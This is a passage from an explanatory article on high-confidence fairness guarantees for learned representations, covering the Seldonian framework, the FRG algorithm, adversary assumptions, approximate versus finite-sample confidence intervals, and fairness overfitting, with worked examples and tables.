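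Asudeh and colleagues stress that their method alone does not guarantee fair models. One reason is that attributes can each be balanced across groups and still reveal the group when combined. Suppose two yes-or-no attributes always agree for men and always disagree for women, and each is "yes" for half of each sex. The worst-case gap is 0 for either attribute alone and 1 for both together. A certificate therefore has to count the cells formed by combining all the released attributes. Ten attributes with six ranges each could form about 60 million cells.

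Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, calculate the best accuracy that any encoder could achieve on one task at each permitted total variation distance. They prove that the encoder needs only a person's group and the probability of each outcome given that person's features. For a yes-or-no outcome this probability is one number between 0 and 1, so they can divide that range into small intervals and solve a manageable discrete problem. Their computed trade-off between fairness and accuracy was better than the one Balunović and colleagues achieved with normalizing flows. Smola and Smola tested three older kinds of fair encoder and found that most kept much less predictive signal than the theoretical limit allows. A producer can use these benchmarks to estimate how much accuracy a better encoder might recover, but they are themselves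 estimated from data and do not certify any particular encoder.

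## How can a user set the permitted gap and the confidence in advance?

FARE reports a bound for an encoder that already exists. FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), a procedure by Luo and colleagues, instead takes ε and δ as inputs and uses them to train the encoder and to decide whether to release it.

### The Seldonian design

FRG follows a design that Thomas and colleagues named Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They developed it because the usual way of discouraging unfairness is hard for non-specialists to use. A common method is to minimize

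prediction error + λ × unfairness

and to let the user choose the weight λ. But nobody can tell from λ alone how unfair the result will be. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on 1,000 job applicants, where the aim was to keep the difference between two groups' average prediction errors below 0.1. Half the right weight left the difference well above 0.1, and twice the right weight made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. They found the right weight only by drawing many samples from a population they had invented, which no real user can do.

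A limit such as ε is easier to choose because the user understands its units. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) describes the same mismatch for systems that choose actions. Users know how much risk they will tolerate, but the available algorithms need settings such as a penalty weight, so users have to find by trial and error which setting gives which risk.

In the Seldonian design, the designer looks for an algorithm that is as useful as possible but returns an unacceptable solution with probability at most δ. Thomas and colleagues (2019) let the user define what is unacceptable through a measure g, which is above zero for unacceptable solutions. The user doesn't need to know the value of g for any particular solution. For FRG, g is the worst-case gap minus ε.

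In a test of the design on the records of 43,303 university students, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian methods kept the difference in average error between the sexes within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

An algorithm that always refuses also satisfies the condition, so a Seldonian algorithm is only worth using if it rarely refuses. Thomas and colleagues expect the design to work best where a fallback already exists. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the patient keeps the current insulin policy if the algorithm can't find a safe improvement. The lender's fallback matters too, because FRG counts a refusal as fair even though applicants get no protection if the teams respond by training on the raw records.

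### The algorithm

With 50,000 applicants, ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, FRG works as follows:

1. Split the records at random into a search set of 45,000 and a test set of 5,000.
2. Use the search set to find an encoder that is useful and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Fix the encoder, and train a separate adversary to predict sex from the representations of the search set.
4. Run the encoder and the adversary on the test set, and calculate an upper bound on the adversary's gap with error probability δ. (The experiments use Student's t interval.)
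5. Return the encoder if the bound is at most 0.10. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and stop.

### Searching for an encoder

In the experiments, the encoder is one half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns each record into a probability distribution over representations and draws Z from it. The other network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the record from Z and S. The search in step 2 maximizes

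E[ log p(X given Z, S) ] − KL( q(Z given X, S) ‖ N(0, I) )  subject to  Û ≤ 0

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the records well, so it favors representations that keep information. The second term measures how far each record's distribution of Z is from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every record. Subtracting this term limits how much Z reveals about any one record. Û is the predicted test result, which is the predicted upper bound minus ε.

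The decoder receives the applicant's sex separately, so the reconstruction can be good even if Z does not contain it. The encoder also takes sex as an input, so the office has to know each applicant's sex to encode the record. The search does not require outcome labels. If the office has some, it can add a term for predicting them, but this improved predictions only slightly on the Adult and Health data.

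To handle the constraint, FRG combines everything into one quantity:

L = −E[ log p(X given Z, S) ] + KL( q(Z given X, S) ‖ N(0, I) ) + λÛ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower L, and adjusts λ, the constraint's weight, to raise it. λ grows while Û is positive and shrinks, though never below zero, while Û is negative. The user therefore no longer has to guess the weight. If training settles on a bad value of λ, FRG may return no encoder or a useless one, but the test still limits how often it returns an unfair one.

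Predicting the test result also requires an adversary, and training a new one after every small change to the encoder would take too long. FRG therefore keeps one adversary throughout the search and updates it with 1 to 10 training steps after each change.

### The inflation factor

The search checks a long series of encoders against the same records, so the one it settles on will look fairer on those records than on new ones. Without a correction, it would often fail the test. Thomas and colleagues' general algorithm therefore doubles the margin during the search. It requires

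average of the estimates of g + 2 × t × s / √n ≤ 0

and the final test uses the same formula without the 2. Here n is the size of the test set, even though the average and the standard deviation s come from the search set. This detail matters for FRG, whose search set is nine times as large as its test set. A margin based on the size of the search set would be only a third as wide as the margin in the test, so it would take a factor of 3 just to predict the test correctly.

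FRG makes the factor adjustable and calls it α, with a value of 2 in the main experiments. The printed formula is Û = α × (upper bound − ε). Raising α in this formula can't make the constraint stricter, because the product is at most zero exactly when the upper bound is at most ε. It only changes how strongly the constraint influences training. In 2023, Luo and colleagues instead doubled the width of the interval, and α is presumably meant to generalize that doubling.

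Luo and colleagues tested the factor on the Adult data with very strict values, ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01:

| Inflation factor | Runs that returned an encoder | AUC for predicting income | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5 | 0% | – | – |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.25, 2.75 and 3.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With a factor of 1.5 or less, every run ended in refusal. From 2.25 upward, every run returned an encoder, but the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Only two of the eight factors gave encoders that passed the test and kept some information about income, and those encoders kept little. At δ = 0.10 and less strict limits, the factor changed the predictions only slightly and did not change the number of refusals.

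The final test doesn't use the factor, so a bad choice doesn't invalidate the guarantee. But the office can't know the right factor beforehand, and it must not try several on the test set to find it. Luo and colleagues created additional datasets to choose their settings and then kept the settings fixed. An office with only one dataset has to choose its settings using the search set.

### Why the guarantee holds

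The proof takes a few lines. Once the search set has determined the encoder and the adversary, the test set is still a fresh sample. Let U be the upper bound from step 4. FRG returns an unfair encoder only if

worst-case gap > ε and U ≤ ε

In that case U is below the worst-case gap, so the bound is false. If U is a valid bound, this happens with probability at most δ whatever the search set was, and therefore also on average over all search sets:

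Pr( FRG returns an unfair encoder ) ≤ Pr( U < worst-case gap ) ≤ δ

The argument doesn't depend on how the search works. A poor search leads to refusals or useless encoders, but it can't raise the probability of exceeding the permitted gap above δ. The theorem assumes that U is a valid bound on the worst-case gap, and proving that is the difficult part.

### Only one attempt

If the encoder fails, FRG does not train and test another, because repeated testing on the same records would raise the error probability.

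Stopping after one failure is stricter than necessary, however. Prinster and colleagues search from safe candidates toward ambitious ones, and accept a candidate only if all the safer ones they evaluated are acceptable too. The lender's office could adapt this idea to FRG:

1. Use the search set to train one encoder and one adversary for each inflation factor.
2. Test the encoders in order from the largest factor to the smallest, each at the full δ.
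3. Stop at the first failure, and release the last encoder that passed.

The office can release an unfair encoder only if the first unfair encoder in the sequence passes its test. The search set has already determined which encoder that is, so it passes with probability at most δ. In the Adult example, the sequence would probably end with the encoder trained at 2.0 or 1.75. The office would avoid both a refusal and a useless encoder without guessing the factor.

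### Unfair encoders among those released

Because FRG can refuse to return an encoder, δ limits the share of all runs that return an unfair encoder, not the share of returned encoders that are unfair. Luo and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that any model their algorithm learns has at least a 1 − δ probability of being fair, which would be true of returned encoders only if FRG never refused.

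Suppose a test at δ = 0.10 passes 90% of fair encoders and 10% of unfair ones. The outcome of 1,000 runs then depends on how many of the encoders that reach the test are unfair:

| Unfair encoders tested | Unfair encoders returned | Fair encoders returned | Unfair share of those returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 810 | 1% |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 900 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

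All four rows meet the formal target. In the last row, every encoder slightly exceeds the limit, so the few that pass are all unfair.

This case is plausible because the search tends to use up the whole permitted gap, since a representation that keeps more information usually allows a larger gap. Thomas and colleagues note that with plenty of data, their algorithms settle on solutions just inside the limit. An encoder that is just inside the limit on the search set has a true gap just over it if it hides sex slightly less well among new applicants. A larger inflation factor moves the encoders further below the limit, so fewer unfair ones reach the test. Thomas and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on unfairness to the search while leaving the test unchanged, which keeps the guarantee and discourages solutions that only just comply.

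When the bound is valid, most unfair encoders that pass have a true gap only slightly above the limit. With 1,000 pairs of applicants and an adversary that labels about half of them as male, an encoder whose true gap is barely above 0.10 passes about 5% of the time. The figure is 5% rather than 10% because FRG gives each end of the interval half of δ. An encoder with a true gap of 0.12 passes about 0.6% of the time.

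A regulator should therefore ask how often the procedure returns no encoder. If this happens in half of the runs, δ must be set to 0.025 to limit the unfair share of the returned encoders to 5%.

A smaller δ may worsen predictions only slightly. Luo and colleagues compared values of δ from 0.01 to 0.15 on the Adult data. Predictions were about equally good at the strict limits, and the larger values had only a marginal advantage at ε = 0.16.

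### The optimal-adversary assumption

The interval in step 4 covers only the gap of the adversary that FRG trained. If that gap is η smaller than the worst-case gap, passing the test at ε guarantees only that the worst-case gap is at most ε + η. FRG's guarantee assumes that η is zero.

If the adversary gives everyone the same label, FRG will certify the encoder at any ε. The measured gap is zero and the predictions don't vary, so the t interval has no width and the upper bound is zero. This can happen even if the adversary is as accurate as possible. In the earlier example, the most accurate rule was to guess the larger group for everyone, so with that adversary FRG would certify the encoder despite its worst-case gap of 0.55.

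Training the adversary to maximize the absolute covariance would avoid this problem, but Luo and colleagues train it to predict the sensitive attribute, which they found sufficient. They don't give a cutoff for turning the adversary's estimated probabilities into labels. If the test uses the probabilities directly, it bounds the difference between the groups' average scores, which can be much smaller than the gap after applying a cutoff.

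The published results suggest that the adversary's outputs varied very little. The Adult test set contains about 817 women, so it gives at most 817 separate pairs. If the adversary labelled about half of all people as women, the t interval alone would add 0.041 to the measured gap at δ = 0.10, so even a perfectly fair encoder would fail at ε = 0.04. Yet FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs. For a perfectly fair encoder to pass that often, the adversary would have to give about 94% of people the same label, unless the test used probabilities instead of labels. An adversary that finds no information about sex may also give nearly everyone the same label, so this doesn't show that the encoders were unfair. But at the strictest limits, an encoder could pass only if the adversary's outputs were this lopsided or nearly constant.

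The choice of training data may weaken the adversary further. FRG trains it on the search set, the same records used to train the encoder to hide sex. A data consumer who knows the sex of some new applicants could train an adversary on records that weren't used to train the encoder, and it might predict sex more accurately.

With more than two groups, even the best possible guesser can miss much of the worst-case gap. Consider three groups of equal size and an encoder with four values:

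| Value of Z | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 49% | 0% | 50% |
| z₂ | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| z₃ | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| z₄ | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The most accurate guesser outputs C at z₁ and z₂, A at z₃ and B at z₄. The gap is 0.51 whichever of the three guesses a consumer treats as the positive prediction. But a model that approves people with z₁ or z₃ approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which is a gap of 1. FRG's theorem for several groups assumes an adversary that produces the largest gap, which an adversary trained to guess the group does not always do. Training a separate adversary for each pair of groups would solve this problem.

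### Reasons to accept the approximation

Luo and colleagues assume an optimal adversary but acknowledge that they only approximate it. They argue that an adversary trained separately is more reliable than one trained jointly with the encoder, the approach used in earlier adversarial methods. They reject the mutual-information bound as too loose and FARE as too restrictive. In their experiments, new models trained to predict the sensitive attribute stayed within the permitted gap in at least 90% of runs.

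Training a new adversary separately helps because an encoder can learn to fool the adversary it trains against. But the new adversary is not guaranteed to be optimal, and Gupta and colleagues warn that a more powerful model may reveal hidden bias. The experimental support is also limited, because Luo and colleagues trained all the downstream models with the standard classification loss, so these models may miss the same gaps as the adversary.

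In an appendix, Luo and colleagues reject a tighter bound on mutual information because of a similar objection, which also applies to FRG's main test. Calculating the bound requires an adversary, and they point out that a weak adversary would make the bound too low.

### How to strengthen the test

The simplest improvement is to use several adversaries. The office could train neural networks of different sizes, a random forest and boosted decision trees, each with several cutoffs, including one at the base rate. It would then compute an upper bound on the test set for each combination of adversary and cutoff, and use the largest.

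Using the largest bound does not require dividing δ among the adversaries. One combination has the largest true gap, and training determines which one before the test. The largest bound can be too low only if the bound for that combination is too low, which has probability at most δ. Using the largest bound also weakens the assumption, because only one combination has to be optimal. However, more encoders that are fair fail the test, because the largest of many estimates tends to be too high.

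The office can also test how strong its adversaries are by adding a known leak to a copy of the representations, for example by slightly shifting one coordinate for 5% of the women, and checking whether the adversaries detect it. If they miss it, the office has no reason to rely on them to detect unknown leaks. Adversaries that detect it may still miss other kinds of leaks.

The office may be able to do without the assumption, because a variational autoencoder draws Z at random and the high-probability bound for noisy encoders therefore applies to it. For the Adult test set, with 817 women and about 1,640 men, the margin is 0.046 at δ = 0.10. A limit of 0.04 therefore cannot be certified, but a limit of 0.08 can be if the total variation distance computed from the test records is at most 0.034. With 50 dimensions, that distance may be close to 1 unless the encoder adds a great deal of noise,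 so the office would probably have to constrain the distance during the search. The guarantee would not apply if the office released the center of each distribution, as users of autoencoders often do, instead of a random draw of Z.

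## When is approximate coverage acceptable?

Luo and colleagues compute FRG's upper bound with Student's t, which assumes that averages of the held-out predictions are normally distributed. Averages of yes-or-no predictions are never exactly normal, so the true error probability differs from δ. The lender's office should find out by how much before it relies on the certificate.

### The argument for approximate intervals

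Thomas and colleagues reserve the name Seldonian for algorithms that meet the formal target as stated. They call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on "reasonable but false assumptions" such as normality, as FRG does when it uses a t interval.

They defend such algorithms mainly on the grounds that exact guarantees can take an impractical amount of data. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the most spread-out distribution possible, whereas the t interval uses the spread in the sample. For example, suppose a predicted grade can be wrong by up to 4 points in either direction, so the difference between a man's error and a woman's can be anything from −8 to 8, but its standard deviation is only 1. With an error probability of 5% for each limit, the Hoeffding margin is about 12 times as wide as the t margin, and Hoeffding's inequality would need about 140 times as many records to give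 the same margin.

In 2017, Thomas and colleagues described quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a middle ground, and argued that a shortage of data does not justify returning to methods with no guarantee. They also considered a weaker standard, under which an algorithm is acceptable if nobody could use its own data to show with high confidence that it broke the limit. They understandably found this unsatisfying, since almost any algorithm would pass with a small enough sample.

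Two further arguments are that scientists widely use t intervals, even in high-risk medical research, and that the observed failure rates are low. Luo and colleagues choose Student's t for the same reasons. Wide use is the weaker argument, because researchers can accept an approximation that is inaccurate for small groups or rare predictions.

### The argument for finite-sample intervals

Jovanović and colleagues require a bound that holds at the actual sample size and for any data distribution. An asymptotic bound, which holds only as the sample size approaches infinity, gives no strict guarantee for a fixed sample, and a company that relies on it may face fines or damage to its reputation. They accept that weaker guarantees may be enough for other uses. Most of their examples of unacceptable approximation also involve something other than asymptotic bounds, such as replacing the best possible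 adversary with a small neural network.

The two sides agree more than it seems about what to tell users. Thomas and colleagues say researchers should state every false assumption clearly. They add that nobody should relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by restricting it to problems where the average is exactly normal, when on real problems the average will be only approximately normal. Luo and colleagues list the normality assumption among their limitations, but in their abstract they promise high-confidence guarantees without mentioning it.

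The data argument is also weaker for demographic parity than for grades. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier et al., 2022) presents an algorithm that limits the long-term effects of a classifier's decisions, such as the effect of a loan decision on applicants' savings two years later. The user can choose between a t interval and Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces normality with the weaker assumption that the values are bounded. The values in that paper can have a wide range because the method multiplies some outcomes by large weights to make up for decisions that the old classifier seldom made. A yes-or-no prediction is always 0 or 1, so the lender's office doesn't need to assume boundedness, and the range is small.

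### Failure rates in experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the approximation on the student records from their grade-prediction experiment. They trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, applied five definitions of fairness between the sexes, including demographic parity, and set δ to 0.05. For each definition, they varied the amount of training data and ran 250 trials. Only their Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions. Both needed a reasonable amount of data to return solutions and lost little accuracy. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two established methods for fair classification, each violated at least one definition.

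In 200 independent trials of a diabetes simulation, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased the prevalence of low blood sugar, even though its objective penalized this. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, which gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1.5%.

These results are good, but they measure how often the whole procedure returns an unacceptable solution, not the interval's coverage. Suppose an encoder has a true gap of 0.02, the interval's upper bound is 0.015, and the permitted gap is 0.04. The bound is wrong, but the experiment counts a success because the true gap is within the limit. The procedure can therefore have a low failure rate even with an inaccurate interval, if the search usually produces encoders well inside the limit.

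The number of trials also limits how precisely an experiment can estimate the failure rate. With 250 trials and a true failure rate of 5%, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem but not a minor one. Luo and colleagues ran only 20 trials for each setting. With that few, a procedure that failed 20% of the time would have about a 21% chance of failing at most twice and so appearing to meet a 10% limit. Neither set of fairness experiments can confirm an error probability as small as the 0.2% that FRG assigns to each limit on the Income data.

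### What the approximation gains on the Adult data

FRG's held-out set for the Adult data has about 817 women and 1,643 men. The table shows the smallest gap that each method can certify on this set at δ = 0.10, which is the upper bound when the measured gap is zero:

| Interval | Valid at every sample size | 50% of predictions positive | 10% of predictions positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding on pairs | Yes | 0.086 | 0.086 |
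| Clopper-Pearson with a union bound | Yes | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| Hoeffding, groups separate | Yes | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Exact unconditional, using only the measured difference | Yes | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Student's t on pairs | No | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| Normal approximation, groups separate | No | 0.035 | 0.021 |

Hoeffding's inequality on pairs needs more than four times as many records as the t-interval to reach the same margin. An exact unconditional interval also gives a finite-sample guarantee, but without needing that many records. Its bound is about 0.036, slightly tighter than the t-interval on pairs when predictions are balanced, because it uses all 1,643 men. It could certify FRG's strictest main limit of 0.04 if the measured gap were close enough to zero.

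The approximation still helps when predictions are imbalanced. When 10% are positive, the t-interval on pairs gives a bound about a third smaller than the exact unconditional bound. An office whose adversary outputs probabilities instead of labels also has fewer exact methods available, because the counts are no longer binomial, but it can still use Hoeffding's inequality or a betting interval.

### Where the approximation fails

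Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 2% of women and to no men, and the held-out set has 100 of each. The true gap is 0.02. The chance that the sample contains no positive predictions at all is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The sample standard deviation is then zero, so the t interval has no width and the office would certify any limit, however strict. This happens in 13% of samples, although each limit is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. A smaller δ does not help, because it only increases the multiplier applied to zero. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the women's rate would be 3.0% at an error probability of 0.05 and 5.2% at 0.005.

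Samples with a few positive predictions cause a milder version of the same problem. When positives are rare, a sample with too few of them also has too small a standard deviation. The estimate is then too low and the interval too narrow, so the upper limit is too low more often than intended.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that the textbook normal interval for a single rate has erratic coverage, and that common rules about when it is safe cannot be trusted. With 100 observations and a stated confidence of 95%, the coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6%, but 91.1% at a true rate of 10.7%. The drop occurs because a sample with six positives has an upper limit of about 10.66%, so its interval includes the first rate but not the second. The errors are also lopsided. At 10.7%, the upper limit is too low in about 8% of samples, more than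 three times the intended 2.5%. This is the dangerous direction for a certificate, because it makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### Small groups and small error probabilities

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova make a similar point about tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation, which they consider appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They show that it usually makes error bars much too narrow on small, specialized benchmarks.

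A large dataset can have the same problem. In FRG's held-out set for the Income data, the two smallest groups have only about 234 people each, and each of the 50 limits has an error probability of 0.002. The next table shows how often the t upper limit for one group's rate is actually too low. The first column of results also applies to 100 pairs when the other group receives no positive predictions.

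| True rate | 100 people, intended 5% | 234 people, intended 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.3% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

The second column, which has the larger group, shows smaller errors in percentage points but much larger ones relative to the intended failure rate. At a true rate of 10%, the limit for 234 people fails more than five times as often as it should, compared with about twice as often for 100 people. An inaccuracy of one percentage point is small relative to an intended failure rate of 5%, but it is five times an intended rate of 0.2%. The normal approximation is least reliable in the far tails, and dividing δ many ways puts every limit there.

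When two groups of equal size have similar rates, the skews of their errors largely cancel in the difference, so a t-interval computed on pairs is fairly accurate. FRG's method for several groups bounds each rate separately, so the skews don't cancel, which adds to the problem.

### When the error would change a decision

These failures matter less for FRG's published settings than they appear to in the table. An encoder can be wrongly certified only if its worst-case gap is above ε. For the guess that produces this gap, the higher of the two groups' rates must then also be above ε. The smallest ε that Luo and colleagues tested on the Income data was 0.16, so a higher-rate group of 234 people would have at least 37 expected positives. The first few rows of the table therefore don't apply at that limit.

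The way δ is divided also leaves a large margin for error. For a fixed adversary, one guess and two groups determine the true gap, so the final bound can be too low only if one of two limits is wrong. Their intended error probabilities add up to 0.4%, far below the δ of 10% that the user allowed. The stated calculation is inaccurate, but even if those two limits fail several times as often as intended, their total error probability stays within δ.

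The Adult data leave less margin. Suppose the encoder leaves 4% of women recognizable, and the adversary labels only those women as female. The true gap is then 0.04. With 817 pairs, the t upper limit falls below 0.04 in about 7% of samples instead of 5%. This 7% error rate is still within δ = 0.10 because FRG assigns only half of δ to each limit.

The reserve is too small at stricter settings. Luo and colleagues also ran FRG on the Adult data with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01. If 3.5% of women are recognizable in the same way, the upper limit is too low in about 1.3% of samples, which exceeds both the intended 0.5% and the full δ of 1%. The approximation was therefore adequate for the main Adult experiment but not quite for this one, assuming the adversary was good enough in both cases.

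### Conditions for using an approximate interval

The office can check the first condition before the test by multiplying the size of the smaller group by ε. If that group has the higher rate and the gap is at the limit, the product is the smallest number of positive predictions to expect in it. For FRG on the Adult data at ε = 0.04, the product is 33. At δ = 0.10 with half assigned to each limit, about 20 expected positives are barely enough to keep the actual error within δ, and 30 would be a more cautious minimum. Smaller values of δ require more. The textbook minimum of 5 or 10 is too low, since the table shows an error of 11.7% with 10 expected positives among 100 people.

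After the test, each group should contain at least that many positive and that many negative predictions. Negatives matter because a rate near 100% causes the same difficulty as a rate near zero. If either count is too small, the office should use an exact Clopper-Pearson interval instead. It may not lose much precision, because this interval gets narrower when predictions are mostly positive or mostly negative.

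The second condition is adequate coverage in a simulation near the limit. The office takes pairs of true rates that differ by just over ε, draws predictions at its actual group sizes, and counts how often the upper bound falls below ε. It must try the whole range of possible rates, not just the observed ones. In the example with no positive predictions, a simulation based on the observed rates would show perfect coverage because it would never produce a positive prediction either.

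For a fixed yes-or-no model, two groups and an interval that keeps them separate, the office can calculate the chance of a false bound directly instead of simulating it. The Adult held-out set allows about 1.3 million combinations of positive counts, and a computer can add up the probabilities of those that give a false bound. If the worst result exceeds δ, the office can widen the interval until it doesn't. If the calculation covers every pair of rates, the widened interval has a finite-sample guarantee. This removes most of the disagreement between the two positions in the simplest case, since the office can get that guarantee while keeping the t formula.

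A third check is to compare the approximate interval with a finite-sample one chosen in advance. For the lender's first model, with approval rates of 54% and 50%, the t bound was 0.077 and Hoeffding's bound on separate groups was 0.095. Both are below a permitted gap of 0.10, so the decision doesn't depend on normality, and the office can report the finite-sample bound. If the permitted gap were 0.08, only the t interval would certify the model. That result might be enough for an internal comparison of models, but a regulator should ask for the coverage calculation or more records.

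Finally, the office should disclose the approximation in the certificate. The quasi-Seldonian regression algorithm in the 2017 paper by Thomas and colleagues, for example, begins with a list of its assumptions, including a technical one about how it estimates the variance. A fairness certificate could similarly state the type of interval, the number of people and positive predictions in each group, and the highest error probability found in the coverage calculation.

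### Weak adversaries are a separate source of error

All these checks concern the gap of one fixed adversary. Luo and colleagues list normality and an optimal adversary as separate assumptions, and only the normality assumption becomes more accurate as the held-out set grows.

Suppose the true worst-case gap is 0.15 but the trained adversary produces a gap of only 0.05, with about half of its guesses positive. At ε = 0.10, a test on 817 pairs would wrongly certify the encoder about 65% of the time. The t interval is almost perfectly accurate here, but it bounds the trained adversary's gap rather than the worst-case gap. With 100 times as many pairs, the margin shrinks from 0.041 to 0.004, and the test would certify the encoder almost every time. The smaller test's wider margin happened to offset part of the adversary's weakness. Replacing t with Hoeffding's inequality would not solve the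 problem, because with enough records its bound would also approach 0.05.

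## How do guarantees differ from measured fairness in practice?

Most research on fair representations reports the gaps measured for one or a few downstream models. These gaps can be well below the worst-case gap because the test records show a smaller gap by chance, because the same records were used to choose the encoder or its settings, or because the models are too weak to exploit what the representation reveals about the group.

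### Three sources of error

Chance affects every measurement. The lender's repayment model had a gap of 0.09 on 1,000 men and 800 women, with an approximate 90% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.13. Chance can also make a gap look too large, because the gap is an absolute value. A model with no true gap would still show one of about 0.018 on average in a test of this size.

Choosing the encoder with the smallest measured gap tends to understate the true gap. Suppose the office trains ten encoders, and the repayment model built on each has a true gap of 0.10. The office measures all ten gaps on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and keeps the encoder with the smallest. If the measurement errors are independent and approval rates are near one half, that smallest gap will be about 0.066 on average. With 50 encoders, it will be about 0.05. The chosen encoder's model will still have a gap of 0.10 on new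 applicants.

Weak downstream models also make a representation look fairer than it is, and testing on more records or new ones does not correct this. The office needs stronger models or a bound that holds for all downstream models.

### Fairness overfitting

Training is itself a form of selection, because it searches a huge number of possible models and keeps one that does well on the training records. If the training objective penalizes unfairness, the search favors models whose gap happens to be small in those records. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect as the average difference between a model's gap on fresh records and its gap on the training records. It compares samples of equal size, so the amount by which chance inflates small gaps largely cancels out.

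Their main experiments use COMPAS, a dataset of criminal and demographic records for predicting whether a person will reoffend, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They compared ordinary training with three methods that penalize unfairness. All four overfitted, especially with few training records. Some of the fairness methods overfitted slightly less than ordinary training, while others overfitted up to twice as much. A plausible reason is that a fairness penalty reduces whatever gap between genders appears in the training records, including the part due to chance, while ordinary training ignores the gap.

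Laakom and colleagues also prove a bound. In its simplest form, for n training records with n₀ and n₁ people in the two groups,

average overfitting ≤ √( (n/2) × E[ (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² ] × I(W; V) )

I(W; V) is the mutual information between the trained model's weights W and the features and group labels V of the training records. The less a model depends on the particular records in its training set, the less it can overfit. V excludes outcome labels because demographic parity does not depend on them. For two groups of equal size, the bound is close to √(8 × I(W; V) / n), where n is the number of records. With 2,500 records and 1 nat of mutual information, that is 0.057. If one group makes up 10% of the records, the bound is about 2.8 times as large.

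The information in a neural network's weights is too hard to compute, so the researchers also derive versions of the bound that they can estimate. They arrange the records in pairs and flip a coin to decide which record in each pair to train on. The bound is small if the model's gaps on the two halves reveal little about the coin flips. On COMPAS, the estimated bounds were consistent with the actual overfitting and rose and fell with it.

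A lender could not use such a bound as a certificate, because it limits the average error over many training runs, not the error of a single run, and it concerns the gap of one trained classifier rather than the worst case over a representation. The estimate of the information also has error.

Because the bound is smallest for groups of equal size, Laakom and colleagues tried filling half of every training batch with each group. The table shows the gaps on test data:

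| Method | 250 records | 250, balanced | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing helped in every case, though by very different amounts. The researchers take this as support for their theory, but overfitting should shrink as the training set grows. Without balancing, the gap for HSIC hardly changed when the training set grew from 250 to 2,500 records, so most of that gap was probably not due to overfitting. Balancing may have helped mainly by making the fairness penalty more effective.

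### Twenty-four more classifiers

Jovanović and colleagues examined how much the choice of downstream model matters. They trained a small neural network on one FARE representation of the Health data, with age above or below 60 as the sensitive attribute. The network predicted the Charlson index, a measure of a patient's other illnesses. It was 79.3% accurate and had a gap of 26.2%, the largest gap in five training runs. FARE's certificate, which it computes from the mix of groups in each cell, was 39.1% at 95% confidence.

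They then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, including larger neural networks, logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Half were trained to predict the Charlson index as accurately as possible, and the rest to predict age, which was meant to make the gap as large as possible. All 24 gaps were below 39.1%, but some exceeded 26.2%, even among the models trained only for accuracy. The five runs of one kind of network had therefore missed a larger gap that an ordinary user of another kind of model would produce.

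A regulator with a limit of 30% would have approved this representation based on the first measurement but rejected it based on the certificate. The experiment doesn't show which decision would have been right, because the worst-case gap could be above or below 30%. A classifier with a gap well above 39.1% would have cast doubt on the certificate, but finding 24 classifiers below that level doesn't prove that no other model could exceed it.

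Because the encoder has finitely many possible outputs, the researchers could also have calculated the largest gap any model could have on the test records. That would show how much of the difference between 26.2% and 39.1% comes from the first network's weakness.

Measured gaps and certificates can also favor different encoders. On the California census data, with settings that balanced fairness and accuracy, Jovanović and colleagues obtained these results:

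| Maximum cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 80.3% | 0.045 | 0.144 |

A producer would choose 20 cells by comparing measured gaps, but 5 by comparing certificates. Measured gaps are more dependable for comparing training methods. The general pattern of results stayed the same when the researchers repeated their comparison on the California data with four other kinds of downstream model.

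### FRG against six other methods

Luo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison between a method with a user-chosen guarantee and methods without one. They used the Adult data (41,000 people), the Health data (55,000) and the California Income data (195,000). The sensitive attribute was gender for Adult and Health, and marital status for California Income. Jovanović and colleagues used age as the sensitive attribute for Health, so the two sets of Health results are not comparable.

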